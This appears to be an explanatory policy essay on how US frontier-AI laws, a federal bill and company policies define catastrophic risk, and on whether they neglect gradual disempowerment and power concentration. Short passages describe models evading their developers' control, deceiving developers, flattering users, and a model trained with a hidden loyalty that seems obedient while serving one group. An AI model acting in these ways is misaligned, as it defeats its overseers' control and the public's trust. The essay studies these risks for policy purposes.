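# Countable harms and the definition of catastrophic AI risk in policy

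## What the laws and company policies count as a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, the largest and most expensive general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The central term in these laws is "catastrophic risk", which all three define in almost the same way. It is roughly the danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. A bill in the US House of Representatives uses the same numbers, as does a draft law that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shown to members of Congress. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets a much higher threshold in its safety policy, and the European Union's definition has no number.

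All the American texts focus on countable harm, which can be measured in deaths, injuries or dollars and tied to an event. Diffuse harm is spread over many people, actors and years, and no single event marks it. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their work and judgement. Power concentration here means the use of AI to gather economic, political or military control in very few hands. Lock-in is a situation that has become very hard or impossible to reverse, such as a regime that no opposition can remove.

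Critics argue that the definitions favour dangers that people can test for and count, and so neglect diffuse harms. Defenders answer that nobody can enforce a requirement, or contest it in court, without being able to measure what it covers. Part of this dispute is about whether to use a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what it forbids, while a standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves that to be judged later. The American definition contains elements of both.

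### The common definition, clause by clause

The wording comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the text as it stood shortly before the governor signed it.

The definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a developer's duties begin before anyone comes to harm. Neither the Illinois bill nor the federal one attaches a probability to "foreseeable" or "material". The developer therefore has to judge first whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass poisoning is "material", and a regulator or court may judge the question again later.

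The risk must also be that the developer, by building, storing, using or releasing the model, will "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the main cause. A chatbot's advice can contribute materially to deaths even though the terrorist who used it to build a weapon is responsible for them. Because the clause covers development and storage, it applies to models that a company keeps for its own staff.

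The threshold for a catastrophic harm is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, though summaries often omit them; the committee's own synopsis mentions only "more than 50 deaths". California excludes falls in equity value from the property figure, so a stock market crash does not qualify, whatever its size. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines property as "tangible or intangible property" and has no such exception.

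All of this harm must arise "from a single incident". This requirement applies to both the number of people harmed and the dollar amount, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the bill. If a model helps one group release a nerve agent that badly hurts 60 people, the harm crosses the threshold. If the model instead helps 60 unconnected poisoners who each badly hurt one person, the harm doesn't cross it, even though the total is the same. None of the texts defines "incident", so lawyers could dispute whether a series of linked attacks counts as one.

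The incident must further follow a listed route, one of the ways of causing harm that the definition names. California lists these:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct either is a cyberattack or would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
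- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons route concerns what evaluators call uplift, the added ability that an AI system gives a person to do something harmful. The route for autonomous conduct applies only when the model acts without human oversight, so it excludes a hack in which a criminal directs the model through every stage. The choice of routes also determines what the whole law covers. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as aimed at catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

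The definition has three exclusions. Information does not count if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than this general kind of AI model, since the model then adds no uplift. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. The third exclusion is "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency lawfully uses a frontier model in an operation that kills several hundred people, the risk of those deaths is not a catastrophic risk under these laws. This exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments.

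### How the wording travelled

California's first attempt, SB 1047, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. It defined "critical harm" as "mass casualties" (with no number specified), at least $500 million in damage, or other grave harms of comparable severity. Later American texts have not kept that last, open-ended clause. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of SB 53, SB 1047 would have required a means of shutting models down and forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it, objecting to a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and convened an expert working group whose report became the basis for SB 53.

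SB 53 changed between July and September 2025. The July version set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and allowed the harm to come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a campaign lasting months could have counted as a whole. It also listed a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with or without a human in charge. By September the bill had dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", required the cyberattack to be autonomous, and added exclusions for public information, equity losses and federal activity. The committee's September analysis describes the bill's narrowing as a response to opponents' concerns. But the casualty threshold also fell from 100 to 50, which widened the definition. Newsom approved the bill on September 29, 2025, according to the legislative record at Plural Policy (2025).

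New York also revised its definition. As Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced this with California's "catastrophic risk", which has a threshold of 50 people and counts only harm from a single incident. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to the other two.

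The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) departs from this pattern by including some human-directed hacking in its definition. Its weapons provision covers help with a "cyber weapon" as well as the older categories, and the help need only be "not publicly available", whereas California requires it to be expert-level. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

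By December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without her co-author Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, so the July text may never come to a vote.

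Anthropic's draft became public on October 16, 2026, when Politico reported on it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but lists fewer routes to catastrophe: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's controls. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft mirrors the language of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.

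The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling the most serious risks of its models, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses this definition along with other criteria to decide which risks to track.

| Text | People dead or seriously injured | Damage | Single-incident rule | Implied dollars per casualty | Status in December 2026 |
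|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No | Cannot be computed | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Incident, scheme or course of conduct | $10 million | Superseded |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | $20 million | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first signed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | $10 million | Superseded |
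| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | $20 million | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | $20 million | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | $20 million | Introduced, not enacted; one author is revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Not reported | $20 million | Draft shown to lawmakers |
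| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | About $100 million | Company policy (version of April 2025) |

### What the numbers imply about people and dollars

The column of implied dollars shows each threshold's dollar amount divided by its number of people. $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million each, and divided by 100 people it is $10 million. No legislature has stated such a rate as its aim, but when California and New York halved the number of people and kept the dollar amount the same, they doubled the weight of a casualty relative to property, intentionally or not.

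OpenAI's figures are too loose to give an exact dollar amount per person. Their lowest plausible reading is 2,000 people and $200 billion, or $100 million per person. These totals are 40 times California's threshold for people and 200 times its threshold for property. A large developer in California must still explain how it assesses risks at the state's thresholds, whatever thresholds it sets for itself.

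The rates cannot be used to convert one kind of harm into the other, because the halves of the threshold are joined by "or" and nothing in the texts allows them to be added together. An attack that seriously injured 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would cross neither half. Because a serious injury counts the same as a death, the rates are figures per casualty, not the value of a life.

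The laws also do not provide for routine adjustment of these numbers. California's Department of Technology must review each year who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as a frontier model, but it need not review the definition of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the cut-offs for computing power, revenue and spending after considering inflation and other factors. It would grant no similar power over the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and inflation will slowly lower the real value of the dollar figure.

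### What depends on the definition

A second set of numbers determines which companies have duties. In all three states, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The operations count is an observable proxy for how capable and dangerous a model is, which people cannot observe. The definition of catastrophic risk then determines what those companies must look for.

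SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, what it does about them, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must also summarise the resulting assessments when it releases a model, and report regularly to the state on risks from models it uses internally. The law does not set a required level of safety. Developers may write about dangers outside the routes to catastrophe that the law lists, but they don't have to.

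The same definition also determines the scope of two other protections. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California protects certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". California's *Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, repeats the definition for this purpose but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", the broader category. New York's amendments removed that state's whistleblower section.

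The definition of catastrophic risk only partly determines which incidents developers must report. A critical safety incident is an event that a frontier AI law requires developers to report, and SB 53 lists four kinds: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) that results in death or bodily injury; loss of control of a model with the same result; and a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. One injured person is enough for the theft and loss-of-control categories, so the threshold of 50 does not apply there. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, drops the injury requirement from both. It would require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was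 hurt, which SB 53 does not.

Deadlines also differ. California allows 15 days, while New York, the engrossed Illinois bill and the federal bill allow 72 hours. All four shorten this to 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury. California caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. New York now allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, down from $30 million in the law as first signed.

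New York's amended law counts more dangers as catastrophic than the original did, but it requires less of a company whose model poses one. The original act barred developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly outside audit. Cooley notes that Hochul's amendments removed both provisions while cutting the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. Illinois's engrossed bill, by contrast, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

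The federal bill would also require the largest developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the US House of Representatives text, that means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The text sets no threshold for benefits and doesn't list the ways they must arise, so a reviewer may count small gains spread over millions of users, even though harms spread in the same way would not count.

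The definition would matter most for the power to suspend a model. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could halt or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the section as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The section would give the Secretary no authority over a model whose dangers fell outside the listed routes, however grave.

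Anthropic's draft keeps the threshold but would require the Commerce Department to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C. to suspend a model. It would bar every other federal agency or officer from suspending one. In June 2026 the government used export controls, without asking a court, to force Anthropic to take its most advanced models out of service for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The 50 people and the $1 billion determine when a company must start explaining itself under a state law, and in the two federal texts they would also limit what the government may do to stop a model.

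## The argument that counting skews attention

Critics argue that defining catastrophe in law by a count of harms steers money, staff and research towards the dangers the definition covers, and that the resulting evidence then makes those dangers look like the only serious ones. Someone can accept this argument and still think that mass poisonings and large cyberattacks are important.

### From definition to evidence and back

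The argument starts with the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer has to address only the listed routes. The developer therefore needs to find out whether its model gives expert-level help with, say, a pathogen. It hires biologists, writes test questions, brings in outside evaluators and publishes a summary of the results with each release. It has no duty to find out whether government departments that use the model are losing the ability to work without it, which is one form gradual disempowerment might take.

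After a few years of model releases, legislators can read a long series of test results on biological weapons, but only essays and forecasts on dependence on AI. If they insist on evidence, the next law will cover weapons again, developers will write new frameworks to comply with it, and the cycle will repeat. A harm for which nobody has built a test stays outside this cycle, and people may mistake the lack of results for a lack of danger.

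Politicians do insist on evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples, including Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In a letter to Newsom about the bill, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Seventeen researchers argued in a separate article that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before it justifies "highly committal" policy.

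The letter also exposes the argument's weakest step, the claim that these laws omit diffuse harms because test results are lacking. In 2024 the letter's signatories thought that evidence was missing for mass casualties too, yet California enacted a casualty threshold a year later. Legislators were evidently willing to act on forecasts for some dangers. Critics can reply that people at least knew how to start testing for those dangers, and that the veto shows a shortage of evidence can stop a bill. Still, the lack of test results can't be the whole reason for the omission.

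### The bias in the evidence

Casper and colleagues, AI researchers at MIT and the Montreal institute Mila, argue that policymakers who wait for evidence inherit the biases of the people and companies that produce it. One of these biases favors what is easy to measure. Researchers can't accurately predict most of AI's social effects in a laboratory, so a purely evidence-based approach neglects some problems simply because they are hard to study.

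Proponents of this argument use prejudice in language models as an example. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make hostile statements about an ethnic group, and can easily spot such statements. Models trained this way still use different words and associations for different groups, but detecting this takes subtler research. Regulators who looked only at the hostile statements would conclude that developers had solved the problem.

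A score may not measure the right thing. The paper cites a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks (standardised tests) of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. Countable harms present the same problem, because a developer can have a precise score for weapons uplift and still know little about what a real attacker could do with its model.

The paper also warns against treating a clean record as proof of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. An AI-assisted attack that killed hundreds of people would also be unprecedented, so this bias leads people to underestimate countable harms as well as diffuse ones.

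*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* bases its remedy on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as nutrition labeling rules do. In the paper's view, weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces evidence. The paper lists 15 process regulation goals, including outside risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and regular reports on how people use a model after its release and with what effects. It calls them all "risk-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on which danger a government has in mind.

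By this definition, SB 53 is mostly process regulation. It contains versions of several of the 15 measures but ties most of them to catastrophic risk. Requiring developers to report on a model's effects in general would produce evidence about diffuse harms. Under SB 53, providing that evidence is voluntary.

Casper and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves. They defend thresholds based on the computing power and cost of developing a model, and make no claim about casualty or dollar thresholds for harm. They concede that computing power and cost can be poor proxies for risk, but argue that nothing better may be available until governments can evaluate AI systems well. If a process regulation uses a poor proxy and covers the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork. This defence doesn't apply to the threshold of 50 people, because if a definition of harm is too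 narrow, the dangers it leaves out may not appear in any company's paperwork.

### Hard numbers and soft variables

Long before AI policy existed, lawyers worried that counting skews attention. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Laurence Tribe, then an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, described a familiar syndrome: "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." He was responding to Finkelstein and Fairley, a legal scholar and a statistics teacher, who had proposed that jurors combine evidence with Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new information.

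In their example, someone has killed a woman with a knife, and the knife bears a palm print like her boyfriend's. Such a print would turn up by coincidence one time in a thousand. Suppose a juror has heard the other evidence and puts the chance that he killed her at 25%. On Finkelstein and Fairley's assumptions, the print raises that chance to 99.7%:

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) = 0.997

Tribe objected that a guilty man might have worn gloves or wiped off his prints, and that someone might have framed an innocent man by planting his knife at the scene. If there is a 10% chance that a killer leaves no matching print, and a 10% chance of a frame-up if the boyfriend is innocent, the answer drops to 75%:

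(0.9 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25 + (0.001 + 0.1) × 0.75) = 0.75

If the type of print is more common and a frame-up is more likely, the correction can reverse the verdict in a civil case. With Tribe's figures, the probability drops from 0.769 to 0.469, below the "more likely than not" threshold.

No juror would have data for either 10% figure. Tribe suspected that two experts had overlooked the possibility of a frame-up because, without such data, it was awkward to fit into their formula. Leaving it out had the same effect as setting its probability to zero. He concluded that a jury might make more mistakes if it quantified some of the important variables than if it quantified none. A legislator who reads a precise estimate of weapons risk but no figure for the risk of lock-in could make the same error.

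Tribe was writing about jury trials, however, and said he had no objection to mathematical analysis as such. In a footnote, he allowed that a professional body with enough skill and time might overcome the temptation. AI developers and their regulators are closer to such a body than a jury is, although Finkelstein and Fairley were professionals too. In a later lecture, *Seven Deadly Sins of Straining the Constitution*, Tribe extended the worry to constitutional courts, warning judges against attending to tangible effects "to the exclusion of intangibles".

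Neither work deals with thresholds in safety law, and Casper and colleagues don't cite Tribe. The analogy is also inexact, because Tribe's jurors hear about both the print and the possible frame-up and give the print too much weight, while a legal definition can exclude a diffuse harm before anyone weighs it.

### One pool of effort and two tasks

Economists have a model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce it with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

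In the version of the model that supports the opponents, a worker divides their attention between two tasks, and an hour takes the same effort on either. The employer can measure results only on the first task and pays a bonus for them. Since an hour on the second task earns nothing extra, the worker puts every hour into the first. If the second task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward a builder for finishing on time. The owner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure.

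For critics of the thresholds, the legislature is the employer and the AI developer is the worker. Work on the listed routes produces tests and summaries that a regulator can check, and work on diffuse harms doesn't. The comparison depends on some assumptions, though, and the main one is that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula for the best bonus contains this term:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

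B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. The best bonus for the measured task is smaller when the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and larger when work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). Monitoring how customers use a model might be an example of the second case, since it could help a developer both catch a would-be poisoner and notice growing dependence.

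The model also assumes that workers will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it among tasks as the employer wishes. If a developer would have spent nothing on diffuse harms anyway, the law can't draw effort away from them. The laws also don't work like a bonus for each unit of output. Since SB 53 sets no required level of safety, a company that has done what its framework promises gains nothing further under the law by hiring another tester. That should weaken the incentive to favor the measured task, though reputation and fear of lawsuits may strengthen it.

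### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, and the benefit from each kind of work is the square root of the number of people doing it. The square root represents diminishing returns, because the first few people on a problem achieve more than the last few. With 60 people on testable risks and 40 on diffuse ones, the total benefit is √60 + √40, or about 14.1. These invented figures illustrate how much the effect of adding testers depends on where they come from.

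| What happens | Staff on testable risks | Staff on diffuse risks | Total benefit | Share of staff on diffuse risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 14.1 | 40% |
| Half of the diffuse-risk staff move | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 20% |
| All of the diffuse-risk staff move | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 100 new people join the testable side | 160 | 40 | 19.0 | 20% |
| 100 new people join, and all of the diffuse-risk staff move | 200 | 0 | 14.1 | 0% |

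If a law causes all 40 people to move to testable risks, the benefit falls from 14.1 to 10.0. Critics fear this outcome, in which the company has more testers and can publish more results but has given up more valuable work.

If the law instead leads the company to hire 100 new people for testable risks, and nobody moves, the benefit rises to 19.0. Testable risks then have four times as many staff as diffuse ones, but the work on diffuse risks is as good as before. An even split of the 200 people would have given 20.0, so the objection is that the new staff achieve slightly less than they could have, which is much weaker than the objection that the law does damage.

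The critics' argument therefore requires diversion, meaning that effort leaves the diffuse harms or fails to reach them when it otherwise would have. Unequal growth isn't enough. Diversion also can't be detected from shares alone. The share of staff on diffuse risks falls to 20% both when half of those staff move and when 100 testers join, but the benefit drops in the first case and rises in the second. Growth can also hide diversion, as in the last row of the table, where the total benefit is back to about 14.1 although nobody works on diffuse risks any more.

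Adding the two benefits assumes they are interchangeable. Someone who thinks lock-in would be permanent, while a society can recover from most attacks, would give the diffuse side more weight and regard the last row as a disaster.

### Who counts as an expert

A company that hires new testers without reassigning existing staff can still draw people away from other research. If the testers would otherwise have been at a university studying the concentration of power, the company's own records won't show the loss, because it happened elsewhere. Funders and government advisers can shift their attention in the same way.

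Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give a philosophical account of how a definition might skew attention. They compare two ways of defining AI safety as a research field. The "Safety Conception" includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, while the "Catastrophic Conception" is limited wholly or mainly to research on catastrophes from future systems. They argue that a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get priority and whom governments treat as experts. Useful work on bias, misinformation or economic harm may therefore lose support and attention if it falls outside the boundary. They recommend the broader conception, partly because they expect it to reduce more harm.

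They say that this influence is indirect and that a concept does not itself hurt anyone. They do not discuss legal thresholds. An argument for a broad research field does not by itself justify a broad statute, because a vague boundary may make a field lose some focus, but in a law it could expose a company to penalties for failing to assess something it could not identify.

The American legal definition is also much narrower than the Catastrophic Conception. One description that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite as an example of that conception includes humanity's "permanent disempowerment", without giving a number. A concern with catastrophe can therefore include the diffuse harms, and the laws leave them out because of the count, the single-incident rule and the listed routes.

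The Safety Conception would not settle everything either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include "private concentration of power and resources" in the field, but say that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. If a small group took control of a government and treated people well, many would still object that nobody had given it the right to rule. They add in a footnote that work in the field generally assumes that people with enough information could measure whether a given harm had occurred. So even this broad conception keeps some of the demand for measurement that critics dislike in the laws.

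### When protection concentrates power

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that some measures against catastrophe can concentrate power. A law could then worsen a diffuse harm even if no researcher stopped working on that harm.

They criticise what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Its tools include export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such measures reduce competition. If only a few companies may build the most advanced models, many other products will depend on them, and a single flaw can affect them all. Only those companies' researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs.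 A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. It favours resilience, spreading defences across society.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and to remain under human control, as electricity and the internet did. If so, they write, inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding matter far more than the catastrophes that others fear. They acknowledge that making AI widely available helps to prevent concentration of power but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Someone who expects such a system soon can accept their whole account of market concentration and still favour restrictions.

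They also offer some support for the first step in the critics' argument. When a car or a plane fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. With social media, cause and effect are extremely hard to establish, researchers still disagree, and regulators have been slow to act. They use the comparison to explain why some industries are safer than others, and do not attribute the difference to any legal threshold.

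Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't count against most of SB 53. They support transparency requirements for developers, whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful events, and say these measures help however AI develops. The argument applies more to the FRONTIER Act's proposed power to suspend models, which would concentrate control in one cabinet secretary, although the thresholds would limit its use. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026 are closer to the nonproliferation tools they criticise.

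## Why disempowerment, power concentration and lock-in fall outside the definitions

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether a catastrophe has to be a single event. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word for "a single decisive event" and not for a combination of events that is bad only in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him as an example of the decisive view of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity's long-term prospects. She also describes an accumulative view, in which smaller harms usually treated as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical point. Her scenario for this view combines manipulation by AI assistants, weaker digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

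The American laws deal with far smaller disasters than Ord does, but like him, they focus on a single event. An accumulative risk may still end in one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as disruptions that build up and weaken society until "a critical event triggers a catastrophe". Suppose hospitals come to depend on AI over ten years, and then a software failure kills 200 patients overnight. Only the failure, not the ten years of growing dependence, has a date and a death toll. Even the failure would fall outside the common definition, because an ordinary software failure is not a listed route.

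Harms can also make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers a cluster that includes disinformation, wider access to weapons and growing inequality. For any two harms A and B that interact in this way:

H(A and B together) > H(A alone) + H(B alone)

Suppose a false rumour would kill 20 people on its own and an AI-assisted epidemic would kill 40. If the rumour also persuades people to refuse the vaccine, 500 die in total. The interaction between the two causes 440 of those deaths, and a developer that assessed each danger separately would miss them. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study.

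### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve ordinary people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP.

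AI could remove the need for human workers without any sudden leap in ability. A company that keeps human managers loses business to a rival whose AI makes faster and cheaper decisions, so it replaces its managers too. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, and people fall further behind AI. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so producers have less reason to make what people want.

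A government that lives on taxes from AI companies likewise no longer depends on a productive population. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Human soldiers and police can also stand aside when a revolt begins or refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that automates them no longer faces either risk. Culture also loses a safeguard. Belief systems that ruined their followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs however badly the followers fared.

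If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying. Each system can carry out the task its user gave it while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. The listed route of a model "evading the control" of its developer or user doesn't apply, because people themselves hand over control.

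The process might not produce any deaths or damage to count, either. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy booms and people may live as well as they do now, but they have less and less say in what it produces. In absolute disempowerment, competition from AI makes land, energy and raw materials so expensive that people struggle to afford necessities. Many might then die from poverty rather than in an incident.

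Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone could lose power this way unless the AI systems were misaligned, pursuing goals people did not intend. Most people would lose their wages, but some would still own companies and collect the income AI generated. Governments could impose a tax of more than 50% on any earnings AI systems kept for themselves. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and coordinate to prevent it. Davidson guesses that such scenarios are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects people to understand a slow process better as it unfolds, and respond then.

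The figure of ten is a guess from notes he calls "very rough". Even if his objection is right, much of the danger remains. He agrees that most people could lose their influence while a small group of owners and officials kept theirs, without anyone setting out to seize power. For the majority, that may be hardly better than the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Davidson also constructs a stronger version of the argument he is criticising, in which the technology for making AI truthful may exist but too few people want it. His scenario includes about 20 leading AI companies, several rival geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt models for particular customers. Customers come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who insist on truthful AI tend to use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

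*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects on sociological grounds that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have shaped new technologies by organising for and against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss resistance, but predicts that those who resist competitive pressure will lose to those who don't, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

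Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could by itself set off major social conflict. Riots over lost jobs could kill more than 50 people in a day and still not count under the state laws, because people would have caused the deaths, not a model acting in one of the ways the laws list.

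### How a few people could gain control

Large projects have always needed many willing people. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders therefore have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but they will no longer need to if AI can replace the staff.

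This would help some leaders far more than others. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and access to the most capable ones could become very limited. If one company automated AI research first, each generation of its systems could improve the next, and rivals might not catch up.

A developer might also train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to follow instructions while serving one person or group. Outsiders with less capable AI might be unable to detect this. The loyalty could then pass to later models, including those that governments and armies use.

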